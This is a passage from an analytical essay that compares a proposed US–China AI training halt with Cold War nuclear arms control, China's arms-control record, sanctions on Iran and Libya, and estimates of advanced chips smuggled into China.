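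He called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. As Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes it, a government should:

1. Announce a new, peaceful policy without ambiguity.
2. Take a step alone that is large enough for the other side to notice but too small to endanger its own security.
3. Invite the other side to take a step of its own choosing.
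4. Take a somewhat larger step if the other side responds, and keep taking small ones if it does not.
5. Answer a hostile move firmly, but without closing the door to further progress.

The third rule is almost the opposite of Schelling's advice on compellence. Schelling thought pressure needs a definite demand, while Osgood thought a frightened opponent would consider any definite demand excessive.

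On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not (Kennedy (1963), in *American University Commencement*). He also asked Americans to re-examine their attitude toward the Soviet Union. The Soviets stopped jamming American radio so that their citizens could hear the speech, and Pravda printed it in full. Khrushchev called it the greatest speech by an American president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Within ten days the two governments had agreed on a hotline, and in about six weeks they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground tests. Over the following months both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, without detailed negotiations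 or verification.

The speech does not deserve all the credit, because in it Kennedy announced that Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to talks in Moscow on a test ban. His promise also committed him to little, since it would lapse as soon as anyone else tested. In Kydd's terms it was a weak signal, although he took some political risk by making it. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. By autumn the exchange of concessions was slowing, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching, though the Johnson administration took some further steps, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013).

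McGuire credits the Cuban Missile Crisis for the 1963 agreements, while Bunn credits Kennedy's restraint. Kennedy's restraint followed the crisis within months, so this case does not show how much each contributed. The crisis may have made both leaders want an agreement, and Kennedy's speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to believe that Kennedy wanted one too.

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush went much further. He pulled most short-range nuclear weapons out of bases abroad, took the nuclear weapons off surface ships and ended the alert status of strategic bombers. Moscow answered with similar measures, first under the Soviet government and then under the Russian one. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever, and they did not require a treaty. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, which gave Moscow its own reasons to bring its warheads home, and the Cold War was nearly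 over. The case shows that one government's restraint can speed up reductions that both governments already want. It is much weaker evidence that restraint can persuade a confident rival to stop something it thinks will make it stronger.

### Agreements before the Cuban Missile Crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from November 1958 to September 1961, while they were negotiating a permanent ban. McGuire's claim that nuclear talks produced nothing of substance before October 1962 overlooks this halt.

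Moscow proposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of its own tests and just before an American series. Eisenhower was furious, and he completed the American tests before joining. Both countries then rushed to test as much as they could before the moratorium began. The Soviets exploded their last two bombs on November 1 and 3, after the agreed start, but Eisenhower did not end the moratorium over them.

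The United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. A Pentagon memorandum that March estimated that further testing would narrow the gap, and Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, argued that a pause would favour the Americans. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviets proposed a halt that could have preserved their rival's lead. Good publicity and convenient timing may explain the proposal. Even so, the case counts against the claim that a trailing country will never agree to a freeze, and partly supports McGuire's view that such a country will want to limit its rival.

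The moratorium failed mainly over verification. By January 1959 American scientists had found that instruments could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5 as they had believed. Washington therefore demanded more inspections. In June 1961 Khrushchev insisted on no more than three a year and renewed his threats over Berlin. American intelligence had judged in April that the Soviets had probably not cheated, because exposure would have done them too much political damage. But the fear that they might cheat later strengthened the American case for testing. Khrushchev resumed testing first, on September 1, and Kennedy followed two weeks later.

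In December 1959, during the moratorium, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets the parties inspect each other's stations at any time. The Soviet Union accepted inspections there while it was resisting them at home, presumably because it had no weapons in Antarctica to hide or give up.

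McGuire's claim is therefore too strong, but a narrower version is reasonable. Before the crisis, the two governments signed no treaty limiting a weapons programme that either was pursuing. In April 1959 Washington offered to ban only atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev called the offer "deceptive to the world". Four years later he accepted something very similar. The crisis probably helped change his mind, but by then both countries had also carried out large new series of tests and had less need for further atmospheric tests.

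### Where chips differ from weapons

The ABM and INF treaties limited the same weapons on both sides, and a halt would likewise limit training runs on both sides. Chip controls differ because one country uses them to withhold goods from the other. When Reagan gave up the Pershings, he removed a threat to Moscow without giving it anything to use against the United States. If Washington lifted the chip controls, it would give China chips it could use to break out of the halt. The controls would also lose their value as leverage if China learned to make the chips itself, whereas the Pershings would have remained a threat for as long as they worked.

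American AI is the closest counterpart to the Pershings, and McGuire expects Beijing to want it restrained. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties without ever helping each other build nuclear weapons, so Washington might be able to negotiate a halt without offering chips.

In most of these agreements, neither side felt that it had lost ground, which also helped. NATO insisted in 1979 on equality "both in ceilings and in rights", and the Soviets thought an American proposal for four US missile-defence sites and one Soviet site was absurd. McDonnell concludes that nuclear cooperation lasts when governments look years ahead, do not expect it to change their relative strength and would find cheating hard to hide. His successful case is a US–Soviet understanding of 1964–66. Washington gave up plans for a nuclear-armed NATO force, which Moscow feared would bring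 West Germany closer to the bomb, and the understanding opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It would be harder to persuade China to accept a halt that froze an American lead. Beyond some point, extra nuclear weapons also add little, because each side can already destroy the other, but nobody knows whether AI has such a point.

The analogy with AI is weakest on verification. Missile silos and large radars are visible from space, so the ABM Treaty could rely on satellites. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. Underground nuclear tests are therefore a better comparison than missiles. In 1963 the two governments avoided the problem of verifying these tests by leaving them out of their test ban, and they went on testing underground for decades. A similar AI agreement would cover only the largest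 training runs, at sites that inspectors could watch, which would be closer to pacing AI development than halting it.

The INF Treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but it took them a long time. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country could fly over the other's territory to check that it was not preparing for war. The Soviets rejected it within two weeks. Eisenhower acknowledged privately that the United States would learn more than the Soviets, since the locations of American bases were well known. The United States could also have used the information to choose nuclear targets. Inspections of Chinese data centres would raise the same problem.

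An AI agreement would also become outdated faster than the US–Soviet treaties did. The ABM Treaty's negotiators tried to cover weapons that did not yet exist by banning missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space. In the 1980s Reagan's lawyers reinterpreted the text to allow SDI, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. A limit on computing power could become outdated within a few years, because better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same compute. The United States and China would then have to keep renegotiating it.

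Congress was reluctant to pay for Safeguard, which weakened Nixon's threat to build the system but made his promise to limit it easy to believe. The chip bills now before Congress would instead strengthen the threat to keep the controls and weaken a promise to lift them.

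## Technology denial, sanctions and China's arms-control record

The closer precedents for chip export controls are cases where one government withheld goods to change another's behavior. The United States withheld technology from China over its missile exports in the 1990s, and restricted trade with Iran and Libya over nuclear weapons. Such pressure can lead to talks without a deal, or to a deal that does not last.

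| Case | Withheld goods | Talks | Deal | Lasting compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's missile exports, 1991–2000 | Satellites, fast computers, satellite launches | Yes | Repeated pledges | Partial |
| China's nuclear aid to Iran, 1997 | Nuclear reactors | Yes | Yes | Doubtful after 2001 |
| Iran's nuclear programme, 2006–18 | Oil income, banking, trade | After several years | 2015 | Iran complied, the US withdrew |
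| Libya's weapons programmes, 2003 | Trade and investment | Yes | Yes | Nuclear yes, chemical partial |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1968 | Nuclear technology without inspections | Yes | Yes | Most members |

### Missile exports

In June 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration imposed sanctions over missile technology deals by two Chinese companies. The technology came under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement in which countries restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The sanctions blocked exports of American satellites and fast computers to China. In November China promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and its foreign minister later confirmed the promise in a letter. *U.S. LIFTS MISSILE SANCTIONS ON CHINA* (Morse, 1992) reports that Washington lifted the sanctions on March 23, 1992, to show good faith.

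The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993 over missile transfers to Pakistan. American satellite makers lobbied against them, and Washington lifted them after China repeated its promise in October 1994. The scope of that promise was never clear. In 1996 the State Department said the promise covered both the guidelines and the annex, which lists the controlled items. But by 2000 the department had told Congress that China had accepted only the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service study *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

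China went on helping Pakistan. In 2000, after eight years of deliberation, the Clinton administration concluded that Chinese organisations had supplied Pakistan with complete M-11 missiles. It then waived the sanctions that American law required and resumed reviewing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. In return, China promised on November 21, 2000 not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of exports that would need a licence (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

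Within months a Chinese company had reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts, and in September 2001 Washington sanctioned the company and again blocked satellite exports to China. China published its control list in August 2002, two months before a summit with President George W. Bush. Beijing has apparently stopped transferring complete missiles. But American intelligence agencies reported that Chinese suppliers, mainly private ones, were still selling missile-related goods to Pakistan in 2011.

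US pressure made China's promises more precise, but each time Washington gave relief before it could verify that China was keeping them. Beijing therefore got relief more than once for much the same promise. If Washington traded chips for an AI halt, it could avoid this by lifting the export controls in stages, as inspectors confirmed each step. China would then have to act first and rely on an American promise to lift the controls.

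Washington was also rewarding China's restraint on missiles with satellite exports that might improve those missiles. Fear that such exports helped China's rocket makers was behind the 1998 satellite law. Offering chips as a reward for an AI halt would raise the same problem.

Beijing may have made its 2000 pledge partly to keep Congress from requiring sanctions on Chinese arms exporters. The Senate had defeated Senator Fred Thompson's bill to require them, but Republicans were likely to try again. If the bill did influence Beijing, the chip bills now before Congress may give Washington more leverage while Congress can still drop them than after they pass.

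### Reactors in exchange for ending aid to Iran

The 1997 bargain over Iran more closely resembles a trade of chips for an AI halt, because Washington offered technology that China wanted for itself. The United States had signed an agreement in 1985 to sell China nuclear power reactors but had not carried it out. Before a summit in October 1997, China pledged to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and President Clinton promised to implement the 1985 agreement.

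American intelligence agencies at first reported that the pledge appeared to be holding, but dropped that statement in 2001. In 2003 the CIA director said Chinese firms might be backing away from it. Beijing had pledged to give up sales to another country's nuclear programme, whereas a halt would restrict its own AI developers. It may therefore have more reason to cheat on a halt than on the pledge, although it can probably monitor a few large AI companies more easily than many small exporters.

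The episode also shows that a transfer can stay hidden for more than a decade. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found that China had supplied Iran with 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991. The transfer did not break the 1997 pledge, which came later.

On May 5, 2004, shortly before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China also signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The group's members sell reactors only to countries that open all their declared nuclear sites to inspectors, but existing contracts were exempt. China later agreed to build two more reactors there and argued that an earlier agreement covered them, which American officials disputed. Before a halt, the US and China would have a similar reason to rush training runs or chip orders, as the Americans and Soviets rushed nuclear tests in 1958.

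### The treaties China joined

China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as discriminatory for two decades before joining it in March 1992. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so joining did not limit its arsenal. France had announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five outside the treaty. Beijing also wanted to recover its standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. CRS's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996) credits pressure from the United States and others, and reports that this pressure had since weakened.

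The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty required more of China. China had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in test data. Most other countries wanted a ban, and Japan suspended grant aid to China in 1995 over its continued testing. China completed a final series of tests, began a moratorium on July 30, 1996, and signed the treaty in September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. In 2020 the State Department raised concerns about activity at China's test site but did not show that China had conducted a test.

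The nuclear test ban is the best evidence that China might accept a freeze while it is behind. The ban applied equally to every country, and many of the countries pressing for it were not China's rivals. But China had finished testing the smaller warheads it wanted, and it needed only enough of them to retaliate against an attack. An AI halt would suit Beijing as well as the test ban did only if Beijing thought its existing models were good enough.

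China has also accepted foreign inspectors. In April 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspections of commercial chemical plants. Inspectors have since made hundreds of visits to Chinese sites. They look for a few listed chemicals, so they learn much less about China's economy than inspectors of its data centres would.

McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms-control commitments poor. That is fair for its missile pledges, but less so for its treaties. The Congressional Research Service noted in 1996 that Chinese missile transfers had broken pledges and American law but no treaty, because the Missile Technology Control Regime is not a treaty. China may have a better record with treaties partly because they required it to give up little. Even so, the difference is a reason to write a halt as a treaty with exact definitions and inspectors, instead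 of relying on a statement by two presidents.

### Arms control as a struggle

McGuire's claim that Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages has a basis in Chinese military writing. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers do this, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. The textbook also recognises that American and Russian arms control can benefit China by reducing the risk of nuclear war and limiting military spending. UCS (2015), a study by the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, found the edition far clearer about nuclear arms control than earlier ones.

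"Struggle" sounds more hostile in English than in Chinese official writing, where the Communist Party uses *douzheng* for almost any contest, including diplomacy and anti-corruption campaigns. A government can treat negotiations as a contest and still sign an agreement, as Moscow did in 1972. But the textbook suggests how military planners in Beijing would interpret a proposal that froze an American lead.

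Luo Xi (2020), a researcher at the same academy, writes that the United States and Russia have lowered the threshold for using nuclear weapons and left Cold War arms-control treaties one after another. Luo recommends that China adjust its nuclear posture in light of its security environment, defensive policy, capacity to build weapons and arms-control diplomacy. Luo treats the treaty withdrawals as part of the threat to China, so distrust of American commitments may matter as much as suspicion of arms control itself.

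Some Chinese experts are less wary. Wu Riqiang, a security expert at Renmin University in Beijing, argues in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that US–Soviet negotiations show how regular dialogue and openness about new weapons can build confidence and prevent miscalculation. Wu wants China to learn from those talks and develop an approach that protects its own interests. Researchers at a civilian university probably have less influence on military policy than the academy does.

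### The nuclear talks that stopped in 2024

Rivalry between the United States and China has directly stopped nuclear arms-control talks. American and Chinese officials met on November 6, 2023, and in January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing risks. In June Washington approved two arms sales to Taiwan, worth about $300 million and mostly spare parts for F-16s. On July 17 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China had suspended the talks because of arms sales to Taiwan. He added that Washington must respect China's "core interests" if it wanted dialogue, according to The Citizen's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales*.

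Gregory Kulacki, who works on East Asia at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that the arms sales were the only reason China suspended the talks. His *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024) pointed to the disappointing results of official and unofficial talks. Later events support him. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, according to Mint's *Trump-Xi summit*. That was more than 35 times the value of the June 2024 sales, yet five months later Xi hosted Trump and agreed to a new AI dialogue. Beijing seems to act on its objection to arms sales when it expects little from the talks.

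Some cooperation also continued after the suspension, including the Lima pledge on nuclear launch decisions four months later. But the nuclear talks stayed frozen for more than two years, and Beijing kept the same condition. In October 2026, Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had said arms-control talks were possible if the United States respected China's key interests.

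In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and did not mention arms reductions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry had called it unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic to expect China to join three-way disarmament talks at this stage, because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries, the Bulgarian news site Vesti reported. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026). The United States had about 3,700 warheads in 2024.

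China's position on warheads fits McGuire's view that it will not accept limits while it expects to catch up, but counts against his remedy. For decades China was much further behind in warheads than it is now, and instead of seeking a deal to limit the American arsenal, it told the two largest nuclear powers to cut first. It could safely wait because a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. Whether it could safely wait in AI depends on how decisive an American lead would be.

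Concessions on Taiwan could also become a condition of a halt. According to 陳 (2026), in *川普見習近平談對台軍售恐違「6項保證」？*, Trump told Fox News in May that approval of new arms sales to Taiwan depended on China, and called the sales a very good negotiating chip. If Beijing believed that AI talks could win concessions on Taiwan, it would have a reason to join them, but also to suspend them whenever Washington sold Taiwan weapons. A narrow agreement that left Taiwan out would be less exposed to either incentive.

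### Iran's deal and the American withdrawal

Pressure on Iran eventually produced a deal that worked, but the United States later abandoned it. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, yet by 2013 Iran had expanded from a few hundred centrifuges, which enrich uranium, to about 19,000. In 2012 the United States and the European Union cut off much of Iran's oil income and access to banks. Serious talks began only after Washington also accepted that Iran could keep enriching some uranium. Iran's election of a more conciliatory president in 2013 helped too.

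Other countries influenced how much the sanctions on Iran hurt. China voted for four rounds of UN sanctions, and its imports of Iranian crude oil fell 21 percent in 2012. But CRS reports that the fall early that year came from a dispute over prices and payment, and that China later used a loophole to buy more Iranian fuel oil. Washington likewise needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help enforce the chip controls.

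Under the July 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up most of its enriched uranium and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. Washington and its partners lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump nevertheless withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

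Relief from the sanctions on Iran lasted 28 months. Obama had not submitted the nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor, Trump, could leave it without a vote. For Beijing this is a recent example of the assurance dilemma, and Trump would also be the one making the promise about chips. If the Iranian case led Beijing to put the chance of lasting relief at 30 percent, it would lose only 14 by refusing a halt in the worked example, compared with 35 if it were certain of relief.

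If the United States broke a promise to China, China could restrict rare earths again, whereas Iran could not inflict comparable economic harm when the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal. This makes an American promise to China somewhat more credible, but it would also make it harder for the United States to keep up pressure on China for years, as it did with Iran.

### Libya's disarmament

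Libya gave up more than Iran did. The UN had imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya would not hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It suspended them in 1999, after Libya surrendered the men, but American sanctions continued. In March 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached Britain about their weapons programmes. In October Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On December 19 Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

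American and British teams removed the nuclear equipment within months. Libya's purchases from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan included a bomb design that Khan had reportedly received from China in the early 1980s, CRS notes. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. It is hard to tell whether Gaddafi acted because of the sanctions, the invasion of Iraq or the seizure of the ship, since each gave him a reason to give up the program.

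In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government said the disarmament deal with Libya had been a way to leave the country defenceless. Washington had kept its promises on sanctions, and NATO intervened over Gaddafi's attacks on his own people, but other governments could reasonably conclude that giving up weapons had left him unprotected. China would be safer than Libya was, because it would keep its nuclear weapons during an AI halt.

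After Gaddafi's fall, Libya's new government reported mustard agent and artillery shells that he had hidden from inspectors since 2004. The inspectors had missed them despite years of visits in unusually cooperative conditions. Chips are easier to conceal than a factory and, unlike the old shells, could be useful immediately.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. Some proposals for AI copy this bargain, offering access to chips instead of reactors. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. American security guarantees to countries such as Japan and West Germany are a large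 part of the reason, so the number does not show how much access to technology contributed.

The bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had two weaknesses. First, civilian technology helped some countries get closer to a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, used a reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for its first test in 1974. Exporters responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group and withholding more technology, which many developing countries saw as a breach of the original bargain. Second, inspectors checked mainly what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

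Xi urged Trump and Putin to uphold the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when they met in Shenzhen, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. China has good reason to support the treaty, which allows it to have nuclear weapons but forbids them to most other countries. If an AI halt froze the current gap, the United States would hold the privileged position, and China would be closer to the countries that gave something up under the NPT. Those countries accepted unequal terms partly because most of them had no weapons programme to stop.

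### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed, and it changed the view that they rarely work. It found 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, about a third, according to Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. Each case gets two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiplied together come to 9 or more.

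The political scientist Robert Pape went through the same cases and accepted only 5 of the 40, or 4.3 percent of all 115, as the lecture notes *Sanctions Effectiveness* report. He required the target to have conceded most of what was at stake, and he excluded cases that had a more convincing explanation. By his count:

- force, used or threatened, decided 18 of the cases
- the target had not conceded in 8
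- 6 were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions
- the evidence was too thin to judge in 3

Elliott defended the original count of successful sanctions, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagree mainly about cases in which sanctions and force worked together. Libya's disarmament would be one, since the invasion of Iraq is a strong alternative explanation for it. Chip controls would have to meet Pape's harder standard and succeed on their own, because Washington is not threatening force to obtain a halt.

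The measured success rate of sanctions also depends on when the outcome is judged. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) puts the academic consensus at about 40 percent for some meaningful change in behaviour, and calls the Obama administration's sanctions on Iran a success, although Trump had left the 2015 nuclear deal a year earlier. On the scale that Hufbauer's team used, the deal might score 4 for the outcome and 3 for the contribution of sanctions, multiplied to give 12. If the outcome were scored by Iran's conduct after 2019, it might fall to 2 and the total to 6, which counts as a failure. The scores for China's missile pledges would probably also fall if judged by later conduct. Counting deals therefore overstates how often sanctions produce lasting compliance.

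In a later edition, covering 204 cases up to 2000, sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 percent of the time when the goal was a major policy change. An AI halt would be a major policy change for China. Elliott cautions in her slides *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases differ greatly and that the statistical models explain little, so none of these percentages is a forecast for chips.

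Counts of imposed sanctions also leave out threats that worked without being carried out. The threat of chip controls might have achieved more than the controls themselves, but Washington imposed them in October 2022 without first asking China for a limit on AI.

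## How smuggled and hidden chips weaken later verification

An AI halt would begin with a count of the chips each country declared. Inspectors would then watch those chips and any new ones the factories made, so an older chip left out of the count could stay hidden, as Gaddafi's undeclared mustard agent did.

Chip export controls make it harder to count China's chips, in five steps:

1. The controls make advanced chips scarce in China, so Chinese buyers pay more for them than buyers elsewhere.
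2. The higher price rewards people who buy chips through a false end user, a company that claims it will use them itself, and pass them on to China.
3. The manufacturer's records then place the chips with the false end user, and no licence or honest customs form places them in China.
4. When a halt begins, Chinese companies cannot declare these chips without admitting that somebody broke American law.
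5. Inspectors therefore start from a total with an error of unknown size.

Smuggled chips sell at a large premium. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites a Chinese customer's order for servers containing 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. The list of cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a manufacturer's price of about $25,000. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit on three reported deals, more than double BIS's annual spending on export enforcement.

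Tighter controls also seem to increase smuggling. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China by July, according to a Financial Times investigation. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the rise to changes in the controls.

Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, explained in testimony to Congress why a Chinese company would conceal smuggled chips. DeepSeek had written that it trained its models on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. Nvidia could never legally sell DeepSeek the H100, so if DeepSeek had used H100s, saying so would have meant admitting to a breach of American law. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, but Beijing now wants AI companies to buy Chinese chips, so some may prefer that their own government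 doesn't know either.

### Rented chips and Chinese chips

Chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries add to the error caused by smuggling. Epoch AI leaves them out because they never enter China. A developer in Beijing might train a model in a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singaporean firm. Inspectors who counted every chip in China would miss that run, and a halt between only the United States and China would not oblige Malaysia to admit them.

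The November 2026 rule on rented chips should create some of the missing records. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS counts the chips in digitally linked data centres together, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by splitting them among several buildings. Exporters must also report shipments to American-owned buyers in the five countries that now need licences, according to Morrison Foerster. Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. But the American threshold is about 750 H100s, and a halt might need to cover far smaller groups of chips.

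Huawei's output is another source of error, because outsiders have to infer it from supplies of memory and other parts. For 2026 alone, the top of Epoch AI's range is the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s above its central estimate.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers have made three main public estimates of the total, measured either in chips or in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's processing power as a number of H100s.

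| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

CNAS describes its range only as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The exact range in the table comes from Epoch AI, which reran or reported the numbers behind each model. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times, varying its guesses for each unknown. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, a real cloud company buys large numbers directly and sends some on. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls that data patchy and probably unreliable.

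Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, measured in H100-equivalents. The first estimate started with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, which total almost 300,000. Epoch AI lowered that figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that investigators detect about 25 percent of diverted chips, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. This gave 700,000.

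Estimates of how many chips were smuggled depend most on the assumed detection rate. If investigators had correctly identified 150,000 smuggled chips, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI based its 25 percent rate on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

The agreement between the three estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected CNAS's figure forward, and Epoch AI based its count of sellers partly on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

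Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, of which smuggled chips would make up 19 percent at the low end, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the high end.

### What prosecutors have established

In the largest case, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men in March 2026. The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. One of the other men, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty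 in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of those chips as having reached China, because the $160 million includes failed attempts. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026. They said 74 servers had reached China and another 56 had never left Taiwan, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).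 If each server held eight chips, a common design, about 600 chips reached China.

Other cases are at an earlier stage. Federal agents arrested a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). The Justice Department has also charged four people in a case brought in Florida (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*) and three people accused of seeking chips for shipment through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

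These cases show that smuggling happens on a large scale, but they are of little use for an exact count. Prosecutors usually report dollar values, which combine successful and failed shipments. The Super Micro case accounts for half of the chips on Epoch AI's list of allegations, so Epoch's estimate depends heavily on how many of those servers arrived.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company now on the Entity List, shows how many chips can go unaccounted for. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia later found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage or somewhere else Nvidia did not look. The American government has opened a criminal investigation but has not announced charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Head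 Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* notes that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China.

### What the uncounted chips could train

How much the error matters depends on what a country could do with the missing chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Developers rarely get the full rate, so suppose they get 35 percent of it. In a day, one chip then performs:

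10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^19 operations

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size needs about 16.7 million chip-days.

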